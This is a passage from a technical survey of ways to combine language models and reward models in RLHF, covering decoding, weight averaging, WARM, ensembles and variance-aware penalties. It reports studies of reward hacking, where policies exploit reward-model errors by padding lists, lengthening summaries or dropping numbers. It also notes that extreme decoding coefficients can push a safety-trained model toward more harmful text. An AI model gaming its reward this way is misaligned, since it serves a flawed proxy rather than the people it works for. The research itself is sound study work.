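| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
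| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Mean of all ten settings | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Decoding outperformed weight averaging at seven of the ten settings. At every one of them, the averaged model was more helpful but less harmless and less humorous than decoding with the same weights. Using the same preference weights therefore produces different trade-offs in the two methods. Developers could reduce weight averaging's disadvantage by searching for its coefficients instead.

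When the user weights the rewards equally, both methods also score lower on average than the model trained only to be humorous. That model scored −0.11 on helpfulness, 0.45 on harmlessness and 1.64 on humour, an average of 0.66, compared with 0.44 for decoding and 0.39 for weight averaging.

These scores don't include the KL penalty. Combining opposed specialists tends to cancel much of what each has learned, so the combined policies may have moved less from the reference model. A fairer comparison would match the policies on KL divergence, but Shi and colleagues did not measure it because their method picks each token deterministically instead of sampling it.

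With two rewards, decoding gave better fronts than weight averaging for every pair in the assistant task, though reward mixing did better than decoding on harmlessness and humour. When Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison, decoding and averaging nearly tied. Their respective hypervolumes were 1.08 and 1.06 on helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.09 and 1.12 on helpfulness and humour, and 0.62 and 0.61 on summaries. Bone Soup beat both on all three pairs. For models this close together, improving the models being averaged seems to matter more than avoiding the weight-averaging error, and it takes no extra compute to run the final model.

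The difference between merging and decoding is much clearer outside the usual range of coefficients. With weights of 5 for a helpful model and −4 for a safer one, the merged network just repeated a single word, but Shi and colleagues still got fluent text from decoding. That text was far more harmful than the helpful model's own, with a harmlessness score of −14.9 compared with −8.3. Because decoding tolerates extreme coefficients better, it also makes it easier to use a safety-trained model to produce more harmful text.

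Decoding does not help when the specialists were trained without a KL penalty. Shi and colleagues show this with two rewards and four possible answers. The first answer scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and the second answer scores the reverse. The third is a compromise that scores ½ on both rewards, and the fourth scores 0 on both. A user who weights the rewards equally should get the compromise, because its average score is ½ and every other answer averages 0.

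Without a penalty, each specialist puts all its probability on its own favourite answer. The specialists' policies do not depend on which of the remaining answers is the compromise, so no method that uses only these policies can reliably find it. With a penalty, both specialists give the compromise more probability than the worthless answer, and combining their log-probabilities reveals this difference.

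Reward mixing finds the compromise even without a penalty, because the compromise scores highest on the equal mix. Training on Bone Soup's mixtures can find it too, if they are even enough. A specialist's top answer scores $2\gamma-1$ on its mixture, so the compromise wins only when $\gamma$ is below 0.75. Of the three values that Xie and colleagues tried, 0.6 and 0.7 meet this condition, but 0.8 does not.

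## Averaging the reward models instead of the policies

When the proxy reward comes from a learned reward model, developers can also train several reward models, average them into one before reinforcement learning starts, and train a single policy on the result. This reduces chance error in the reward model, which averaging policies does not reduce if they were all trained on the same reward model.

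### How chance in the reward becomes misspecification

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) identifies two separate causes of reward hacking: noisy annotations and systematic biases, such as a preference for long answers. Noisy labels are only one source of chance error in a reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) notes that reward models learn from far less data than language models do, and that the randomness of a short training run also affects the scores.

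Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons and scored the same answers with each. The variance across the ten scores averaged above 4 and sometimes exceeded 10. Some of this could be harmless, since adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change the resulting policy. But the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer, which such a constant doesn't affect, also varied substantially. These figures are only a rough guide because the ten models were linear scoring layers on one frozen network. The figures leave out variation in the rest of the network and, because training was short, may partly reflect the layers' random starting values.

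Reinforcement learning cannot separate such errors from the rest of the reward, so it favours outputs whose errors happen to be positive. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. If a developer samples 16 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, its score is 2.50 above average but its true quality is only 1.25 above average, so half of the apparent gain is error. If the scores are averaged across four reward models with independent errors, the chosen answer's true quality is 1.58 above average, compared with 1.77 under a perfect reward.

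The one-dimensional example shows how to classify this error. Suppose every reward model has a systematic error of 2 and a chance error with variance 1, and each policy run adds its own chance error, also with variance 1.

| What the developer averages | Systematic error | Chance in the reward | Chance in the policy run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one reward model, one policy) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
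| Four policies trained on one reward model | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| Four reward models, then one policy | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 5.25 |
| Four policies, each with its own reward model | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 |

When policies share a reward model, that model's chance error is part of the misspecification, because repeating the reinforcement learning doesn't remove it. The same error is variance if the developer can train the reward model again.

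The last row uses four different proxy rewards, so it is formally different-reward averaging. But it only reduces chance errors and leaves the systematic error at 4. Using different reward models is therefore not enough to correct a systematic error.

### WARM: one reward model made from several

WARM, short for weight averaged reward models, applies the idea of a model soup to the reward. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, proceed in four steps:

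1. They take a language model after supervised fine-tuning and add a layer that turns its internal features into a single score. They train only this layer at first, so every later run starts with the same working layer.
2. They fine-tune several copies on one preference dataset. Each example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Training minimises $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the loss falls as the preferred answer's lead grows. The runs differ in data order, learning rate and dropout, and start from different checkpoints of the supervised stage.
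3. They average the copies' weights equally.
4. They use the averaged network as the reward model for reinforcement learning.

The researchers tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. The preference labels came from PaLM-L, a large language model, rather than from people. They trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on summaries from models that had not supplied the training data. When they averaged $M$ reward models, they always used the $M$ most accurate.

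Linear mode connectivity held for the interpolated pairs of reward models. The averaged networks were more accurate than the interpolation between the two original models' accuracies, but by less than one percentage point at an accuracy of about 76%.

The benefit was much larger in reinforcement learning, where the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors. To detect reward hacking, Ramé and colleagues scored the policies with a larger reward model that they had not used to train them. The scores first rose and then collapsed. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse and generally raised their peak.

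PaLM-L also compared the policies' summaries directly. A policy trained for 3,500 steps on an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model.

Averaging ten reward models delayed reward hacking further but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because the four extra models were less accurate. There was also little left to gain, because even if the chance errors were fully independent, going from six models to ten would only reduce the variance from 17% to 10% of a single model's.

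The best KL penalty was also weaker for the averaged reward model than for a single one. This makes sense, since a reward model with less chance error should stay reliable as the policy moves further from the reference model.

The 79.4% figure comes from comparing two individual policies, so it includes any chance variation from their training runs. PaLM-L also judged the comparison after supplying the training labels. The comparison therefore shows that averaging recovered PaLM-L's preferences more reliably, but it can't reveal a bias in those preferences.

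### A quarter of the labels flipped

Preference labels from people are noisy. Ramé and colleagues cite 72.6% agreement between the labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. To see how bad labels affect averaging, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 25% of the training examples, trained new reward models, and compared weight averaging with prediction ensembling.

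| Data used for the test | Weight averaging compared with ensembling |
|---|---|
| Training examples with flipped labels | Reproduced far fewer of the flipped labels |
| Training examples with correct labels | Slightly less accurate |
| Held-out examples of the same kind | Similar or slightly better |
| Summaries from other models | Better |

A reward model that reproduces a randomly flipped label must have memorised it, because nothing in the two summaries supports the label. The averaged network memorised less than the ensemble, and its advantage grew as the test data became less like the training data. On new data, the advantage was at most about two percentage points.

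Averaging removed some of the damage from the flipped labels, even though all the runs saw the same ones, because each run memorised them differently. On summaries from other models, the reward models reached about 71% accuracy with flipped labels, compared with about 76% without, and averaging recovered only a small part of the difference.

Random label flips are also an easy case because they do not favour any kind of answer. Tired or hurried annotators, however, may rely on simple cues such as length or politeness, and every training run on their labels can learn the same cue.

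### Why weight averaging suppresses rare features

The Taylor argument predicts that weight averaging and ensembling give nearly the same scores, so it can't explain why weight averaging memorises less. Ramé and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified two-layer network.

The first layer either detects a feature $j$ or ignores it. Write $f_{ij}=1$ if run $i$ has learned the feature and 0 if it hasn't, and let $p_j$ be the probability that a run learns it. The second layer gives weight 1 to each feature the run has learned and 0 to the others. In run $i$, the feature's influence on the score is the product of the two layers, $f_{ij}\times f_{ij}$, which equals $f_{ij}$ because $f_{ij}$ is either 0 or 1. (The argument assumes that the features do not overlap.)

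Prediction ensembling multiplies first and averages afterwards, so over many runs the feature's influence is

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_{ij}^2\;\longrightarrow\;p_j .$$

Weight averaging averages each layer separately and multiplies afterwards:

$$\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_{ij}\Big)\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_{ij}\Big)\;\longrightarrow\;p_j^2 .$$

With a finite number of independent runs, the expected influence under weight averaging is $p_j^2+p_j(1-p_j)/M$. The table gives this for three features.

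| Probability that a run learns the feature | Ensembling | Weight averaging, 2 runs | Weight averaging, 6 runs | Weight averaging, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.825 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.067 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The common feature has 4.5 times as much influence as the rare one under ensembling, and about 20 times as much under weight averaging of many runs. If the rare feature is a detail that one run used to memorise a flipped label, suppressing it makes the reward model better. Deeper networks suppress rare features more strongly, because with $L$ layers the influence becomes $p_j^L$. With four layers, the rare feature's influence falls to 0.0016 and the common one's to 0.66.

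A flaw that every run learns has $p_j=1$ and keeps its full influence however many runs or layers there are. Its influence also grows relative to features that only some runs learn. Ensembling gives it 1.11 times the influence of a useful feature that 90% of runs learn, and weight averaging gives it 1.23 times.

The argument concerns how often runs learn a feature, not whether the feature is right, so weight averaging would also suppress a valid but subtle criterion that only one run in five learns. Ramé and colleagues warn that if every reward model relies on summary length, their average probably will too. The persistent length bias in WARP fits this prediction.

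### What the pre-training seed adds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models trained on the same preferences differ. They pre-trained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five versions differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers and writing summaries faithful to their source.

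The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out examples, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but their choices among new outputs differed much more. For both Reddit summaries and helpful answers, two reward models with different pre-training seeds chose a different best output out of 16 more than half of the time, at every model size.

Reward models with the same pre-training seed gave more similar scores than models with different seeds. They also scored each other's top-scoring outputs higher than models with other pre-training seeds did. Repeating only the fine-tuning therefore reveals just part of the error due to chance. The reward models' rankings diverged further as a policy was trained on one of them, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

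The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in pre-training seed or only in fine-tuning seed. For Reddit summaries, they used the largest of these reward models to pick the best of several outputs and counted how often a still larger reward model preferred the pick to the original model's output. The win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for one with different pre-training seeds. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores eventually fell for many single reward models and fine-tuning ensembles. For ensembles with different pre-training seeds, this happened only with the smallest reward models.

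WARM can't use this extra diversity, because weight averaging needs a shared pre-trained model. Developers have to choose between running one averaged network and running every model in an ensemble, which averages out more of the chance error. WARM does add some variety by starting its reward models from different checkpoints of one supervised run, which keeps the pre-training shared.

### Errors that every reward model shares

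Even the ensembles with different pre-training seeds did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that policies acquired whether they trained on one reward model or on an ensemble:

- Policies trained for helpfulness wrote more lists. The share of answers in list format rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members, against roughly 8% in the preference data.
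- Policies trained for summary quality wrote longer summaries, about twice the original length for the ensemble.
- The same policies copied more from the source, and the longest passage in common roughly doubled.
- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote much shorter summaries.
- They also left out numbers, which avoids errors but makes the summaries less specific.

Some of these habits exaggerate a slight preference in the data, where the preferred summaries were a little longer and copied slightly more. The lists are harder to explain, because preferred and rejected answers used them about equally often. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the policy's outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their scores can agree closely and still be wrong.

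In the earlier example of reward hacking, one mistaken reward model with $\beta=0.1$ raised the share of bad outputs from 1% to more than 99%. Suppose three of five reward models give bad outputs +1 and the other two correctly give them −1. The mean score is +0.2, and at the same $\beta$ the share of bad outputs rises only to 7%. With a fifth of the penalty ($\beta=0.02$), however, the share is again above 99%. Averaging reduces the mistaken incentive but doesn't reverse it, so enough optimisation can still lead to mostly bad outputs.

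A more cautious rule would subtract the standard deviation of the five scores from their mean. Here the standard deviation is 0.98, which makes the combined score negative. Eisenstein and colleagues tried this rule, the median and the minimum, but generally found little difference from the mean. If all five reward models give bad outputs +1, none of these rules helps, because the standard deviation is zero and the mean, median and minimum are all +1.

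Shared errors can also affect the evaluation. The larger reward model used to evaluate the policies was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead evaluated the outputs with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data, they found more reward hacking.

Removing a shared error requires changing the data or the training method. Duan and colleagues, for example, build the reward from a small number of non-negative factors to suppress accidental correlations with length or style.

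### Merging experts inside one reward model

WARM and ensembles both require several training runs, but *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) gets its variety from a single run. It starts from a supervised model and replaces each feed-forward layer with eight identical copies of itself, called experts. The same expert is active for every token, while a small router network selects a few of the other seven, so these learn from different parts of the preference data. After training, the method merges the eight experts into one ordinary layer. The always-active expert gets a weight of 0.75, and the others share the remaining 0.25 in proportions fitted to 1,000 comparisons.

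Fu and Xue compared this with an ensemble of four reward models and with a WARM average of three, using a base model with 1.1 billion parameters. The reward models took these amounts of time to train and run:

| Reward model | Training time | Time to score a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Single | About 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Ensemble of four | About 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Merged experts | About 2 hours | 382 ms |

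During reinforcement learning, a larger reward model generally gave higher scores to policies trained with merged experts than to those trained with WARM or the ensembles. This held for versions with four or six routed experts per token. The scores still fell after peaking, so some reward hacking remained.

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share errors with the models it judged. A separate comparison used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. The version with six experts won 22.0% of comparisons against the mean of the ensemble, lost 17.6%, and tied the rest. The version with four experts lost more often than it won. This comparison did not include WARM.

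It is also unclear whether averaging out chance errors explains the gains. The experts learn together in one run, so they share its data order and much of its randomness. The always-active expert also supplies three quarters of each merged layer, so the others contribute only a quarter. The reward models were also weak. The single reward model chose the preferred answer in only 44.6% of a set of helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

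### Moving less where the scores disagree

Banerjee and colleagues use the spread between reward models as information instead of only averaging it away. Their variance-aware fine-tuning applies a stronger KL penalty to outputs whose scores vary more. If $\hat R(x,y)$ is the mean score and $\sigma^2(x,y)$ is its estimated variance, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat R(x,y)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}\Big).$$

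With $\beta=1$, an answer with a mean score of 1 has its probability multiplied by 2.7 before rescaling if the variance is 1, but only by 1.3 if the variance is 4.

The researchers prove that a simplified version of the method is no more likely than ordinary optimisation to produce a policy worse than the reference model. The proof assumes that the reward models' errors average to zero, which rules out reward misspecification. When the reward models share an error, their scores may differ very little. The penalty is then weak, and the policy can move towards an answer that the error overrates more freely than towards a good answer on which the scores differ.

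To test the method, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with it and 80 without it for each of seven combinations of language model and reward. This many runs measure run-to-run variance far better than the two or three seeds used in most studies. In one combination, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the mean of the ten scoring layers and judged the results with a larger reward model. The variance-aware penalty reduced the share of policies that scored below the reference model from 29% to 5%. It made results more consistent, but the mean scores without and with it, 0.31 and 0.34, were not significantly different.

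In the other six combinations, the researchers simulated the noise. A language model gave each text a range of plausible scores, and the researchers drew a random score from that range for training and treated the midpoint as the true reward. The share of policies scoring below the reference model fell in every case, with the largest drop from 36% to 7%. But these rewards had no systematic error by construction, so the results apply only to random errors.

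A stronger penalty could explain part of the improvement. The ordinary runs gave the KL term a weight of 1, while the variance-aware runs multiplied it by the variance of the ten scoring layers' scores, which averaged more than 4 on benchmark answers. The variance-aware policies therefore probably stayed closer to the reference model, which would make their results more alike even if the penalty didn't depend on where the scores differed. Ordinary training with a uniformly stronger penalty would be a suitable control.

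### When a second reward model counts as a different reward

Two reward models never give exactly the same scores, even if they represent the same reward. To decide whether they do, a developer can imagine repeating each training procedure many times with fresh random choices and averaging the scores from each procedure. If the two averages would agree, the models are noisy versions of one reward, and combining them can only reduce variance. If the averages would still differ, the models represent different rewards, and combining them can also cancel systematic errors in opposite directions.

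| What changes in the second reward model | Same reward? | Errors that averaging can reduce | Is weight averaging possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed, data order or settings | Yes | Chance in fine-tuning, including some memorised label noise | Yes |
| Pre-training seed | Yes | Chance in pre-training as well | No |
| Pre-training data or model family | No | Biases of one family, if another errs the opposite way | No |
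| New comparisons from the same kind of annotators | Yes | Random label errors and the luck of a finite sample | Yes |
| Annotators with other views or instructions | No | Biases particular to one group | Yes |
| Criterion | No | Too much or too little weight on a criterion | Yes |

(The "yes" entries in the last column assume a shared pre-trained model and linear mode connectivity. A change of settings counts as the same reward only if the settings do not themselves favour particular kinds of answers.)

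New pre-training can mean a new random seed or a different model family. Eisenstein and colleagues changed only the seed, so their five versions of T5 differed by chance. A different model family brings systematic differences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

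Christian and colleagues found the same pattern across ten leading reward models. Those based on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, and those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships. When they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, more preference data narrowed the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, favoured relationships even more strongly than those based on Gemma, and 100,000 comparisons did not close their gap with either of the other families.

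An ensemble of a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model would therefore fall between the two. This helps a user whose preferences also lie between them, but not one who cares more about achievement than the Llama-based model's scores imply. Adding a Qwen-based model would move the ensemble further from the second user.

**New data** from the same kind of annotators gives a new sample of the same preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues describe earlier work that trained two reward models on separate parts of one dataset, then trained a policy against the first and scored it with the second. The policy's scores from both models rose, but they diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Because the two models shared their pre-training, the gap probably understates the first model's errors.

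If the annotators differ, for example in expertise or taste, averaging can also cancel biases specific to one group. Ramé and colleagues suggested extending WARM to reward models trained on data from different groups of labellers, but did not test this. Weighting these models unequally could then tailor the reward to a particular group of users.

**New criteria** produce deliberately different rewards. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for translation with several reward models at once, including one trained on ratings of translation errors, one that judges naturalness and a general-purpose one. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) trains one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, both from the same version of Gemma, and uses the sum of their scores as a baseline.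 Averaging these two rewards sets a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which may not be the one the user wants. Adding runs does not bring the mean closer to a common true value, because the rewards measure different things rather than giving noisy measurements of the same thing.

Training a policy on the average score of such reward models is the same as reward mixing, so the developer again has to choose the weights before training.

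Real reward models often differ in several of these ways at once. A developer can estimate how much of a difference is systematic by training each kind of reward model several times and comparing the differences between kinds with the differences between runs of the same kind. The comparison should use outputs from policies already trained on one of the reward models, because Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models looked nearly identical on held-out preference data.
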